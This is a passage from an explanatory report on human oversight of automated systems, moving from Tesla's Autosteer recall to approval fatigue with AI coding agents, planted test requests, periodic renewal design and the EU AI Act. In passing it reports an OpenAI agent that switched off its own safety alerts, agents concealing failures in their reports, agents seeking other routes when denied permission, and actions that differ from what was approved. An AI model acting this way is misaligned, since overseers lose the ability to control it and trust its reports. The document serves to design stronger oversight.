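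Tesla's cars could supply the mileage. If two million of them each covered 250 miles a month on Autosteer, they would drive two billion miles in four months. Fatal crashes would accumulate much more slowly. NHTSA found 13 in its three categories over five and two-thirds years. To have an 80% chance of detecting even a halving of the rate, it would need about 49 before the update and 25 after. Each count would take about 21 years to reach, the first at the old rate and the second at half of it.

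The number of crashes can't show whether the remedy worked unless we also know how many miles were driven with Autosteer on. Suppose the update doesn't change the crash rate per mile, but the extra warnings annoy drivers into using Autosteer a fifth less. They drive 400 million miles with it instead of 500 million, and crashes fall from 100 to 80, as if the remedy had worked. If the remedy does work but drivers use Autosteer 25% more, the count stays at 100 and the remedy appears to have failed.

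### Why the drivers' behaviour matters as well

Even a clear fall in the crash rate would not show that drivers had become more attentive, because Tesla was improving the driving software at the same time. If the update for wet roads prevented 30 crashes and the new warnings prevented none, the total would still fall, and Tesla could credit the recall. The remedy was supposed to work by making drivers more attentive, so an evaluator needs to know whether it did.

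Researchers can also detect a change in behaviour sooner than a change in crashes. Suppose drivers on Autosteer look away from the road for an average of 20% of the time, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points between drivers, and the update reduces the average to 17%. Comparing about 400 drivers with the update to 400 without it would give an 80% chance of detecting that difference. For the same chance of detecting a 20% fall in crashes, each group would have to drive more than 1.7 billion miles.

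The hands-on warnings that NHTSA asked Tesla to count are plentiful, but their number alone is a poor measure of the remedy. The update changed the rules that trigger them, so a car could issue more warnings even if its driver behaved as before. Fewer warnings could mean that drivers are more attentive or that more of them have bought steering-wheel weights. In the month-long Model 3 study, escalated prompts became rarer while drivers looked away more.

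A better measure would be defined the same way before and after the update. In cars with a camera, Tesla could apply one definition of looking away to recordings from both software versions, if owners agreed to share them. It could also measure how long drivers take to respond after a hazard comes into view, including in near misses that never enter a crash database. Response time would be a closer measure of readiness than gaze.

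Because Tesla released the update in stages, it could have run a randomised comparison and still repaired every car. Instead, it sent the update first to the cars with cameras and newer computers, so the early and late groups differed in equipment and age as well as software. By the time NHTSA began asking how well the remedy worked, about nine in ten cars had it.

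## Measuring whether people read what AI agents ask them to approve

The developer of an AI agent can test whether users read requests by showing them a harmful one that the agent will never carry out and counting how many refuse it. A carmaker cannot safely run the equivalent test, because it would have to put real hazards in front of its customers. Few agent developers have published such a test. Most of the available figures show how often people approve requests, which reveals little about whether they read them, just as a count of answered hands-on prompts reveals little about whether drivers are watching the road.

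### What the user sees and can choose

An AI agent makes an approval request when it asks a person to allow a particular action. Suppose a programmer tells a coding agent to fix a fault in an app. The agent reads the code, proposes an edit, and then needs to run a shell command, a typed instruction to the operating system, to test the result. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that Claude Code, the company's coding agent, originally stopped at both steps because its default settings required approval for every file write and every shell command. The user could allow the command, refuse it, or click "don't ask again".

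OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, interrupts less often because it works in a sandbox, a restricted part of the computer where it can edit certain files and run local commands without asking. It has to ask before doing anything outside the sandbox, such as contacting an unfamiliar website. The user can approve the action once or approve that type of action for the whole session (OpenAI, 2026). In a snapshot of Codex's use inside OpenAI, 720 of 10,000 actions fell outside the sandbox and would have interrupted the user, according to *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026).

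Users of both agents can also write standing permissions, rules that approve a whole class of requests in advance. A narrow rule might let the agent view proposed changes on GitHub, a code-sharing site, but not alter them. A broad one might allow any command that begins with "python", which permits almost anything, since a Python program can delete files or send them to a stranger.

Many people write broad rules. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule for shell commands, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Five percent allowed every shell command, and another 43% had rules about as permissive as the Python rule. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks switched off.

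Even a careful user may be unable to judge a request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that the prompts show commands but not what they will do to the user's files. "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the file contains. Of the 290 reports analysed in the paper, 31 involved uninformative prompts and 80 involved automatic approval. Some users had chosen automatic approval to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session.

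### How often and how quickly people approve

*How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from Anthropic, reports that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission requests. The company's later count, in August 2026, was 97%. But users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented before starting work. Anthropic takes the contrast as a sign that approving individual commands has become a reflex. The contrast is suggestive, but a plan contains much more to disagree with than a command to run some tests, and rejecting a plan is a normal way to ask for changes.

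No developer appears to have published how long users spend on each request in real work. The closest figure comes from a simulation in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). In it, 34 people from outside the software industry approved or refused 18 actions that an imaginary assistant proposed over a day. They took 142 seconds for all 18, or about eight seconds per request. At four words a second, that is enough time to read 32 words, which would cover a plain description of a purchase but not a long shell command, let alone the script it runs.

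Automatic approval is more common among experienced users. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people who had reached 750 sessions. The second group may have been readier to automate approval from the start, because they were unusually heavy users. The data cover accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day.

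Surveys suggest that much of the remaining manual approval is hasty, though they rely on self-reports. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 107 software practitioners answered questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. But 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, which matter most.

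*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports that 64% of its 203 developers often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The proportion ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet and connected tools. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that chance could explain. Reading the code afterwards is no substitute for reading the request, because a command that deletes a database or copies a password may leave no trace in the code.

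Among developers aware of a security incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of the others. Heavy users may hear about more incidents and approve more requests, but the gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

### Why the approval rate is the wrong measure

A person who approves 97% of requests may be careless, or may be reading every request and finding few to refuse. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, 20 of which the user should refuse. The table compares a careful and a careless user of that agent with a perfect user of a safer agent.

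| User | Bad requests | Bad requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Approval rate | Share of bad requests caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 20 | 18 | 12 | 97% | 90% |
| Careless | 20 | 2 | 28 | 97% | 10% |
| Perfect, with a safer agent | 1 | 1 | 0 | 99.9% | 100% |

The careful and careless users have the same approval rate, although the careful user catches nine times as many bad requests. The perfect user has the highest approval rate. The approval rate sets only an upper limit on how many bad requests a user can have caught. For example, a user who refuses 3% of requests must be approving some bad ones if more than 3% are bad.

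The true proportion of bad requests is probably lower than that. In OpenAI's snapshot, a second AI agent reviewed the 720 requests in place of the user and approved 713. In separate tests on invented cases, the reviewer caught 90.3% of actions that went too far, so it probably missed few bad requests among the 720. A perfectly attentive person would probably have approved about 99% of the 720 too.

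The figures to look for are therefore the share of bad requests caught and the share of harmless requests refused. Both are needed because a person who refused everything would catch every bad request. Measuring either requires knowing which requests were bad. Survey researchers routinely solve the same problem with attention checks, which are planted questions with a known right answer. Wu and colleagues used two in their questionnaire and discarded 27 of the 583 submissions for failing them.

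### What happened when testers saw a dangerous command

Anthropic ran the largest published test of this kind on approval requests. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, one ordinary permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the command did no harm.

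Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. Anthropic's automated reviewer, called auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands. People caught about 17% of them early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

When people catch so few dangerous requests, their approval is almost no evidence that a request is safe. Suppose one request in 100 is dangerous, and people refuse 13.6% of the dangerous ones and 3% of the others. An approval then lowers the chance that a request is dangerous from 1% to about 0.9%, by the same calculation as for hands-on prompts. If people refused 90% of dangerous requests, an approval would lower it to about 0.1%.

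Anthropic published the result to justify making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in manual review looking bad. The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own files at stake, but they knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful than usual. The decline during sessions is harder to interpret than the overall figure, because testers who had clicked through 50 prompts before the dangerous one may have been quicker and less careful to begin with, and Anthropic does not report how it chose when to make the swap.

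Yan's participants who judged every action did far better, blocking 59.6% of those that went beyond the task. But seven of the 18 actions went beyond the task, whereas Anthropic's testers met only one dangerous command in a whole session. The vigilance experiments showed that rare targets are easier to miss. Yan also described each action in plain language, and some of the overreach was harmless. Thirty of the 34 participants let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome, while only seven let it announce publicly that they were travelling.

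Another 35 of Yan's participants first set standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which deferred most decisions. The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but these participants approved 67% of the overreaching actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group without rules. Perhaps setting rules made them feel the assistant was already under control. Yan did not test that explanation, and recruited part of the rule-writing group later without random assignment, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

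*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), a laboratory study, found that people judge their own checking of finished code poorly. Thirty-six people did programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes produced a hidden defect. The code still passed the basic tests provided, so participants could find the defect only by reading closely or trying their own test cases. They found and fixed it in 10 of 36 tasks in the first round. In 79% of the tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at four or five out of five.

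After seeing their results, participants fixed the defect in 18 of 35 tasks in the second round. Feedback may have helped, as it did in Mackworth's radar experiments, though practice could also explain the improvement. A visible failure seemed to make people more careful only briefly. They caught half of the hidden defects in the task immediately after a visible failure, but only one in 11 when a task with correct code came in between. There were so few cases that this difference needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

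### Security warnings over days and weeks

Researchers have run longer experiments on computer security warnings. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) first showed people warnings over a five-day working week while recording their brain activity with functional magnetic resonance imaging and tracking their eye movements. Attention declined over the week but partly recovered from one day to the next. The researchers then ran a three-week field experiment with permission warnings on mobile devices, which let them measure whether people heeded the warnings. Adherence fell substantially.

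Some participants in both experiments received "polymorphic" warnings, whose appearance kept changing, and habituated less to them. In the field experiment, their adherence fell much more slowly and was still high after three weeks. *Paying Attention to Notifications* (2018), a summary from the BYU Marriott School of Business, gives the benefit as "20 percent more of the time", without making clear whether that means percentage points.

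*What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs* (Vance, Kirwan and colleagues, 2017), an earlier paper by the same group, reports that the changing design kept its advantage through all five days. It also concludes that single-session experiments are a valid guide to habituation over a week, which makes the decline among Anthropic's testers more believable. But habituation partly reversed between days, so it is unclear how the testers' decline would continue. A developer who catches 5% of dangerous commands by late afternoon might start the next morning back at 17%, or start somewhat lower each day.

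Approval requests differ from these warnings in ways that could make habituation worse. A developer may answer dozens or hundreds a day, and refusing one holds up work they asked for. Drivers learned the timing of hands-on prompts, but an approval request has no deadline, so the easiest habit to form is clicking "approve". *The Fog of Warnings* (Vance, Eargle and colleagues, 2025) reports that people disregard security warnings more when they confuse them with everyday notifications. A coding agent that uses the same kind of box for a harmless test and a mass deletion makes that confusion more likely. Changing the box's appearance may get people to notice it, but does not explain what a command such as "python3 setup.py" does.

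### Approving less and interrupting more

Experienced users may supervise differently rather than less. In Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, people with about 10 sessions interrupted Claude Code in 5% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work between the user's messages), and more experienced users interrupted in about 9%. Anthropic argues that newcomers seldom need to interrupt because they approve each step beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

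Watching the general direction of an agent's work, rather than reading each command, is a reasonable way to supervise if mistakes can be undone. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions agents take through its public API are irreversible. Someone supervising this way may also notice that the agent has misunderstood the task, which a reader of individual commands could miss. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% of developers said they intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task, and 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

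But more frequent interruptions do not show that people catch more harmful actions. When Anthropic had Claude sort the reasons for 500,000 interruptions, the most common, at 32%, was that users were supplying missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% interrupted because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. None of the five most common reasons was a dangerous action. An agent that runs without approvals may also do more in each turn, giving the user more chances to interrupt. And an interruption comes too late to stop a command that deletes something in a fraction of a second.

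There is little evidence on whether experienced users are better at detecting faults, and it is discouraging. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, experience with agents did not predict who found the hidden defects, but skill in Python did. The success rate was 17% among beginners and 57% among advanced programmers, though those groups had only six and seven people. Knowledge of the subject may matter more than familiarity with the tool.

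Anthropic's records of real use also suggest that approving each step offers weak protection. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But another AI model graded the harm, and users chose their own mode. Those who keep manual approval on may do so because they work on more sensitive systems, where mistakes do more damage.

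### Detection after weeks of use

No published study has measured whether people still detect harmful requests after weeks of using an agent. Anthropic's analysis of about 400,000 sessions found that users spend an average of 20 hours a week with Claude Code, so within days they have more exposure than any single-session test provides. Vance and colleagues followed people for three weeks, but they studied warnings on mobile devices. Records from experienced Claude Code users show what they approved and when they interrupted, but not how many harmful requests they missed.

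Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans have run in auto mode by default, so people also see far fewer approval requests. In OpenAI's snapshot, automated review reduced interruptions from 720 to three. People who are asked so rarely may read each request more attentively, or they may have lost track of what the agent is doing. Nobody has published a catch rate for this arrangement either.

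A study of long-term use would not have to be large. A developer could recruit volunteers who agreed to occasional tests and show each of them one harmless imitation of a dangerous request, randomly assigned to the first or sixth week. Testing each person only once would keep them from learning to expect it. About 300 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 14% to 7%. The developer would also have to report how many volunteers had switched to automatic approval by the sixth week, because those still answering requests might be the most careful.

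## Designing periodic human confirmation for an AI agent

People who have to answer every request from an agent miss most of the dangerous ones. A developer can ask them less often by using renewals, in which the agent loses its authority to continue unless a person periodically confirms it. If a renewal is badly designed, people will click through it by reflex, much as drivers came to answer the hands-on prompt by nudging the wheel.

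### Where agents differ from cars

Hands-on prompts and periodic confirmation both use an easy act as a proxy for supervision. Clicking "continue" takes less effort than reading what an agent has done, so people learn to click without reading. Failures are rare in both cases and become rarer as the machine improves. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply Bainbridge's irony of automation to agents and argue that "oversight degrades the overseer." Part of their evidence for lasting damage comes from users' own reports and from a brain-activity study of people writing essays, a task very different from reviewing an agent's work.

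An AI agent can wait longer for human confirmation than a driver-assistance system can. Suppose an agent handles a company's customer accounts by reading emails, matching payments to invoices, sending reminders and issuing refunds. If the clerk responsible for it ignores a renewal request on Friday evening, the agent can wait until Monday with little harm, whereas a car at 70 mph cannot wait for its driver. The agent's designer can therefore insist on an answer, and can ask a question that takes a minute.

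But the clerk has more to work out than the driver, who can see the truck by looking up. The clerk has to reconstruct what happened from a record, and *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself. The agent might export a customer list, save it in a shared folder and then give a contractor access to that folder. Each step could be routine, but together they leak the list. A camera can at least check that a driver is facing the road, but no sensor can tell whether a clerk looking at a log understands it.

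### Presence, understanding or consent

A renewal can show that a responsible person is still there, that the person knows what the agent has done, or that the person agrees to what it will do next. Each of these requires a different kind of answer from the person.

| What the renewal must show | Suitable answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | A tap or fingerprint | Whether the person has read anything |
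| Understanding | A correct answer about recent work | Whether the person wants the work to continue |
| Consent | A choice of next steps, with stated limits | Whether the person knows what has happened so far |

Checking that someone is present is enough to stop a forgotten agent. If the clerk changes jobs and nobody takes over the accounts, an agent that requires a daily tap will shut down within a day. But the company may later mistake that tap for proof that the clerk reviewed the refunds. A designer who needs all three has to ask for all three, and should ask less often because answering takes longer.

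### An answer that depends on the work

Login systems have already replaced a bare tap with an answer that carries information. Many services send a prompt to the user's phone after the user enters a password. A thief with the password can trigger prompts until the owner approves one, which security staff call a fatigue attack. Weinert (2022) reports in a Microsoft blog post, *Defend your users from MFA fatigue attacks*, that about 1% of users accept a simple request on the first try. Cisco Talos' *How are attackers trying to bypass MFA* draws on 15,000 catalogued attacks from June 2023 to May 2024 and reports that users accepted 5% of the fraudulent prompts. Most users who accepted had received only one to five prompts, so habit or confusion probably explains more of these approvals than exhaustion does.

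With number matching, the login screen shows a two-digit number that the user must type into the phone. An owner who didn't start the login can't see the number, so they can't approve the login absent-mindedly. A thief could still find a way to get the number to the owner, but repeated login requests alone would not be enough. *Implementing Number Matching*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, recommends the method as an interim measure but describes phishing-resistant login as stronger.

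Weinert writes that number matching and additional context, such as the location of the login, "eliminated MFA fatigue attacks when enabled" in live customer environments. The claim is plausible because number matching makes blind approval almost impossible. But Weinert was writing for the company that sells the product, and he gives no counts and does not separate the effects of the two changes, so a designer cannot tell how large the benefit was.

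An experiment with a weaker version shows why users should have to type the number. In *Usability and Security Analysis of the Compare-and-Confirm Method*, Jubur, Saxena and Reegu (2025) showed 65 people a code on both the login screen and the phone, and asked them to approve the login only if the codes matched. Participants could approve with a tap. They approved 97% of the genuine logins and 49.56% of the fraudulent ones, whose codes did not match. They took about eight seconds on average in both cases, and 72% rated their confidence in the method's security at four or five out of five. Users in an earlier study detected only 31% of similar attacks on ordinary prompts, but that was a separate experiment, not a control group. Jubur and colleagues did not test typed codes.

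A renewal prompt for an agent should require more than copying a number. Typing a code from the bottom of the log would show only that the clerk had the log open. Bainbridge describes operators who wrote down instrument readings without noticing what they were. A better prompt would ask which of four customers received the largest refund since the last renewal. The answer can change each time, and the clerk has to look at the agent's work to find it.

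Suppose half the people who reach this question have read the record. Those who have read it answer correctly 90% of the time, and those who haven't guess correctly 25% of the time. A correct answer raises the probability that the person has read the record from 50% to 78%. Two correct answers to independent questions raise it to 93%, but 19% of people who have read the record will get at least one wrong, so anyone who answers wrong should be shown the record again rather than penalized.

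Software outside the agent should write the questions from the raw log. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents concealed failures in their reports, and they recommend checking an agent's summary against the log. The questions should cover the largest and least reversible actions, since a clerk could know every customer's name and still overlook a payment to the wrong account. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest that reviewers record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation. The clerk could estimate the day's refunds before seeing the total. A large gap between the two would point to a problem that a multiple-choice question might miss.

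### Setting the period

The period depends on how much harm the agent can do before the next renewal. If *L* is the largest loss the company will accept and *r* is the fastest rate at which the agent can cause loss, the period plus the time allowed for an answer must not exceed *L*/*r*. Suppose the bank caps the agent's refunds at $400 an hour and the company will accept a loss of $1,000. The agent may run for two and a half hours without a renewal, so if the clerk has half an hour to answer, the agent must request renewal at least every two hours.

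The calculation works only if something enforces the cap. An agent with unlimited access to the bank account could empty it in a minute, and no renewal period that people would tolerate is short enough to prevent that. Hands-on checks in cars similarly miss short lapses of attention that start and end between checks. Actions that do serious, immediate damage need separate approval or an outright block.

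Some damage can be undone only for a limited time. If the company keeps backups for seven days, a renewal that covers deleted records has to come early enough for someone to restore them. A designer can also require a renewal after, for example, 50 actions or $500 of refunds instead of after a set number of hours, so that an idle agent doesn't interrupt anyone.

### What happens when nobody answers

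*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends pausing the agent if the user doesn't respond, and telling users that this will happen. Similarly, if a user doesn't respond to a login prompt, the service denies the login, typically after 30 seconds to a few minutes, according to Jubur and colleagues.

Pausing an agent takes more care than denying a login because the agent may be in the middle of a task. If it has refunded a customer but not yet marked the invoice as refunded, whoever resumes the work might refund the customer twice. Before it stops, the agent should finish or reverse the current step, record where it was, cancel the jobs it has scheduled, and stop any other agents it has started.

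The pause should not depend on the agent's cooperation. Salerno and colleagues note that agents are designed to look for another route when someone denies them a permission. The safest arrangement is to give the agent passwords and keys that expire at the end of the renewal period, so that the bank and the email server reject its requests even if it carries on.

A few agents cannot safely stop. One that adjusts the cooling in a data centre should switch to fixed settings and call an engineer, just as a car keeps steering while it slows down. For other agents, the designer should make sure that a pause disrupts little work. A clerk who loses a night's work because a renewal request arrived at 2 a.m. has a good reason to write a script that answers the next request. It would be better for the agent to ask at 5 p.m., so that the clerk can authorise a limited list of overnight tasks.

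### What a renewal authorises

A renewal should state which task may continue, which tools the agent may use, how much it may spend and when the permission ends. Otherwise, permissions tend to pile up. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) warns that "always allow" choices reduce fatigue but silently widen what the agent may do. Each renewal could list the user's standing permissions and let the unused ones lapse.

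The scope should also exclude anything the user has not considered. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that in October 2026 an OpenAI agent instructed not to send messages on a workplace chat app switched off security alerts, and that the company could not satisfactorily explain why. The scope should therefore state that no routine instruction permits changes to monitoring.

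Salerno and colleagues propose that permission prompts show whether the user can recover from an action. This would help the clerk distinguish drafting an email from sending one, which a general permission to "use email" does not do. The software must also check that the agent does exactly what the clerk approved. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* cites research on "approval laundering", in which the agent's action differs from the one approved.

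### When people automate their answers

Some people will automate any check that interrupts them often enough, as many users of coding agents already do with automatic approval. A question about the agent's work is only slightly harder to automate than a tap, because a second AI model can read the log and answer it. Requiring a fingerprint keeps a script from answering alone, but it proves only that a person is present.

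As with steering-wheel weights, it makes sense to remove the motive for defeating the check before punishing anyone. The designer can let users delegate low-risk renewals to an automated reviewer, provided the record shows that a program approved the work. This is more useful than a record that falsely names the clerk as the approver.

Mitchell and colleagues describe signs that a reviewer has stopped reading. Review times fall while the approval rate stays the same, or fail to rise when the work becomes more complicated. The reviewer disagrees less and stops asking for more information, even when the stakes are high. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that collecting such data is workplace surveillance, and that people will adapt to whatever an employer measures. A reviewer rewarded for long review times, for example, can leave the window open without reading, so these signs are a better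 reason to test reviewers than to reprimand them.

### Planted test requests

Airports have tested their baggage screeners this way for years. Threat image projection inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag. When the screener suspects a threat and presses a button, the system immediately reveals whether it was a test. If so, the screener examines the bag again without the added image. The tests measure how well screeners detect threats, give them feedback and show them threat images more often.

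The largest published evaluation supports using test images to measure screeners' performance. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1,199,838 test images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The system aimed to add a threat image to 2.9% of bags. Screeners' scores on these images predicted the results of nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which auditors tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint.

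But the scores need a lot of data. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 tests per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people. For decisions that affect an individual, they recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 and ideally more than 0.9. By the formula they used, those levels would take about 170 and 390 tests. An office clerk who saw one planted request each working day would need about eight months to reach 170. A team of ten would reach 100 tests in two weeks, so an employer can soon learn how well the team detects bad requests but should be slow to judge any one person.

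Tests must also look real. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), professional screeners judged that 34% of a sample of test images contained visible artefacts or implausible scenes, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% when the system added the threat to loose items in a tray and 8% when it added the threat to a bag. Screeners who learn to spot the artefacts may get high scores without getting better at finding weapons. A planted refund request with an odd customer number would cause the same problem.

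Planted tests may improve detection as well as measure it. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls, with a T in only 10% of the ordinary trials. Students found more of the Ts in the ordinary trials when the researchers added 50 test trials with known targets and feedback. In a further experiment with two different targets, the benefit for each target depended on how often it had appeared in the test trials. Tests that always show a mass deletion may therefore do little to help a clerk notice a misdirected payment.

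Measures that increase detections can also increase false alarms. In an experiment simulating breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that added targets led participants to find more tumours, but false alarms rose almost threefold, to about 20%. Participants became more willing to report a tumour but no better at telling one from healthy tissue. A clerk who expects a trap may similarly refuse legitimate refunds, so the employer has to track the rates of both detections and false alarms.

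Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting errors to test the people who review agents' work, and suggest a break, a change of task or retraining for someone who misses them. The software must never let a planted request reach the agent's tools. It should reveal that the request was planted as soon as the clerk answers, so that the clerk doesn't warn a customer about a refund that never existed. Clerks should know that the system tests them, as airport screeners do.

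### An example with 200 requests a day

Suppose the agent makes 200 requests in an eight-hour day and one in 500 is harmful. Over 250 working days, that comes to 50,000 requests, 100 of them harmful. The clerk could review every request and catch 20% of the harmful ones, somewhat more than Anthropic's testers caught. Or software could rank the requests and send the clerk only the riskiest 20 each day. Suppose these include 80% of all harmful requests, and the clerk catches 70% of those.

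| Harmful requests in a year | Review all 200 | Review the riskiest 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the clerk | 100 | 80 |
| Caught | 20 | 56 |
| Approved by mistake | 80 | 24 |
| Carried out without review | 0 | 20 |
| **Total missed** | **80** | **44** |

Reviewing only the riskiest tenth of the requests cuts the number of harmful actions missed by 45%. Reviewing all 200 requests at eight seconds each takes 27 minutes. In the same time, the clerk could spend 80 seconds on each of the riskiest 20.

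The result holds as long as the clerk catches more than 25% of the harmful requests in the short list. Nobody has shown that people reach a 70% catch rate in real work, although participants in Yan's simulation came fairly close when judging only 18 actions. The ranking matters just as much, because if it puts fewer than about 29% of the harmful requests in the short list, the clerk would catch more by reviewing everything, even at a 20% catch rate.

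A good ranking is difficult to build. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, tested an AI risk scorer on 125 coding actions, chosen mainly because they were hard to judge. To catch every dangerous action, the scorer had to send nearly all the safe ones to a person too. Turan then simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews and becomes less reliable with each one after that. The share of dangerous actions that got through was 57% when the reviewer saw every action and 42% when the reviewer saw 64% of them. Turan notes that the benefit of reviewing less follows from the assumed fatigue. No human reviewers took part. The best share to review in the simulation was still far above the 10% in the clerk's short list, because the scorer ranked hard cases poorly.

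One planted request a day would also make harmful requests more common in the clerk's list. The day's 20 riskiest requests include a real harmful one about once every three days, or 1.6% of the list. Adding a test raises the share of harmful requests, real or planted, to 6.3%, which should make the real ones easier to notice if the tests resemble them.

Renewals protect against a different failure, in which the clerk goes home and forgets the agent. Suppose the clerk has 15 minutes to answer each renewal, and while the clerk is away, the riskiest requests wait but the agent carries on with the rest. The table shows how long the agent can run if the clerk leaves right after answering a renewal.

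| Renewal period | Longest unsupervised run | Actions without review | Chance of at least one harmful action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 45 minutes | 17 | 0.7% |
| 2 hours | 2 h 15 min | 51 | 2.2% |
| 8 hours | 8 h 15 min | 186 | 7.9% |
| No renewal, over a weekend | 64 hours | 1,440 | 47% |

Requiring a renewal every eight hours, rather than none at all, brings most of the benefit. Shortening the period to 30 minutes reduces the risk further but interrupts the clerk 16 times a day, which would encourage them to automate the answers.

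The table limits how long the agent can run without a person, but a fault can last longer than that. If the clerk has a 70% chance of noticing a continuing fault at each renewal, and the chances are independent, 30% of faults survive the first renewal and just under 3% survive three. With two-hour renewals, a fault could last six hours even if the clerk answers every one.

### More confirmation or more automatic limits

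Supporters of human checks during the work argue that automatic limits cover only foreseen dangers. Mitchell and colleagues point out that nobody can list every sequence of actions an agent might take, so testing it beforehand cannot replace supervision while it runs. They reject the reply that better-behaved models will soon make supervision unnecessary, because it relies on advances that nobody has demonstrated. They favour letting the agent finish a logical unit of work, so that the reviewer can judge related actions together, over adding more approval clicks. They also favour a reviewer who does not benefit from the work.

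The opposing view is that people's attention is too limited to use on routine requests. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Microsoft told a US government consultation that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to human reviewers. Anthropic and Perplexity both identified approval fatigue as a core vulnerability. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a typical arrangement in which some rules block dangerous actions unconditionally, others approve low-risk ones, and a person decides the rest. The designer writes the rules according to how reversible each action is and how much damage it could do.

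Attackers can also exploit frequent confirmation requests. In Turan's simulation, an attacker hid one malicious action among harmless ones. When the system sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, 50 harmless actions gave the attack a 40% chance of success. When it sent 26%, the attack failed unless there were at least about 100 harmless actions.

The low catch rates for individual requests favour automatic limits on routine work. But the limits may be incomplete, and a second AI model that reviews actions may misjudge the same cases as the agent. In May 2026, *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* described risk-based screening as the only approach that claimed both low fatigue and high security, and found no commercial product using it. Claude Code's auto mode has since become a default, so evidence from ordinary use should accumulate quickly. Automatic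 limits also work well with occasional renewals. A spending cap stops a large refund even if the clerk isn't paying attention, but only a person can say whether the company still wants the agent to send reminders.

### The legal duty of human oversight

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. An agent that only matches payments to invoices would probably not count as high-risk. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise the Act, the people responsible must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the system's output, guard against relying on it too much, and override, reverse or stop what it does.

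These duties do not apply yet because the EU postponed them in the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect in July 2026. For the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, the date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The delay covers sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which include Article 14, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. For high-risk AI in products already subject to EU safety law, such as machinery, the date is 2 August 2028.

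Regulation 171 specifies how many seconds a driver may look away, but Article 14 sets no renewal period and no minimum catch rate. Mitchell and colleagues complain that such rules barely address whether people can realistically do what the law expects of them at each decision. A company that asks only for a click would have little evidence that its clerks can detect anomalies. Results from planted requests would provide some evidence of whether they can.
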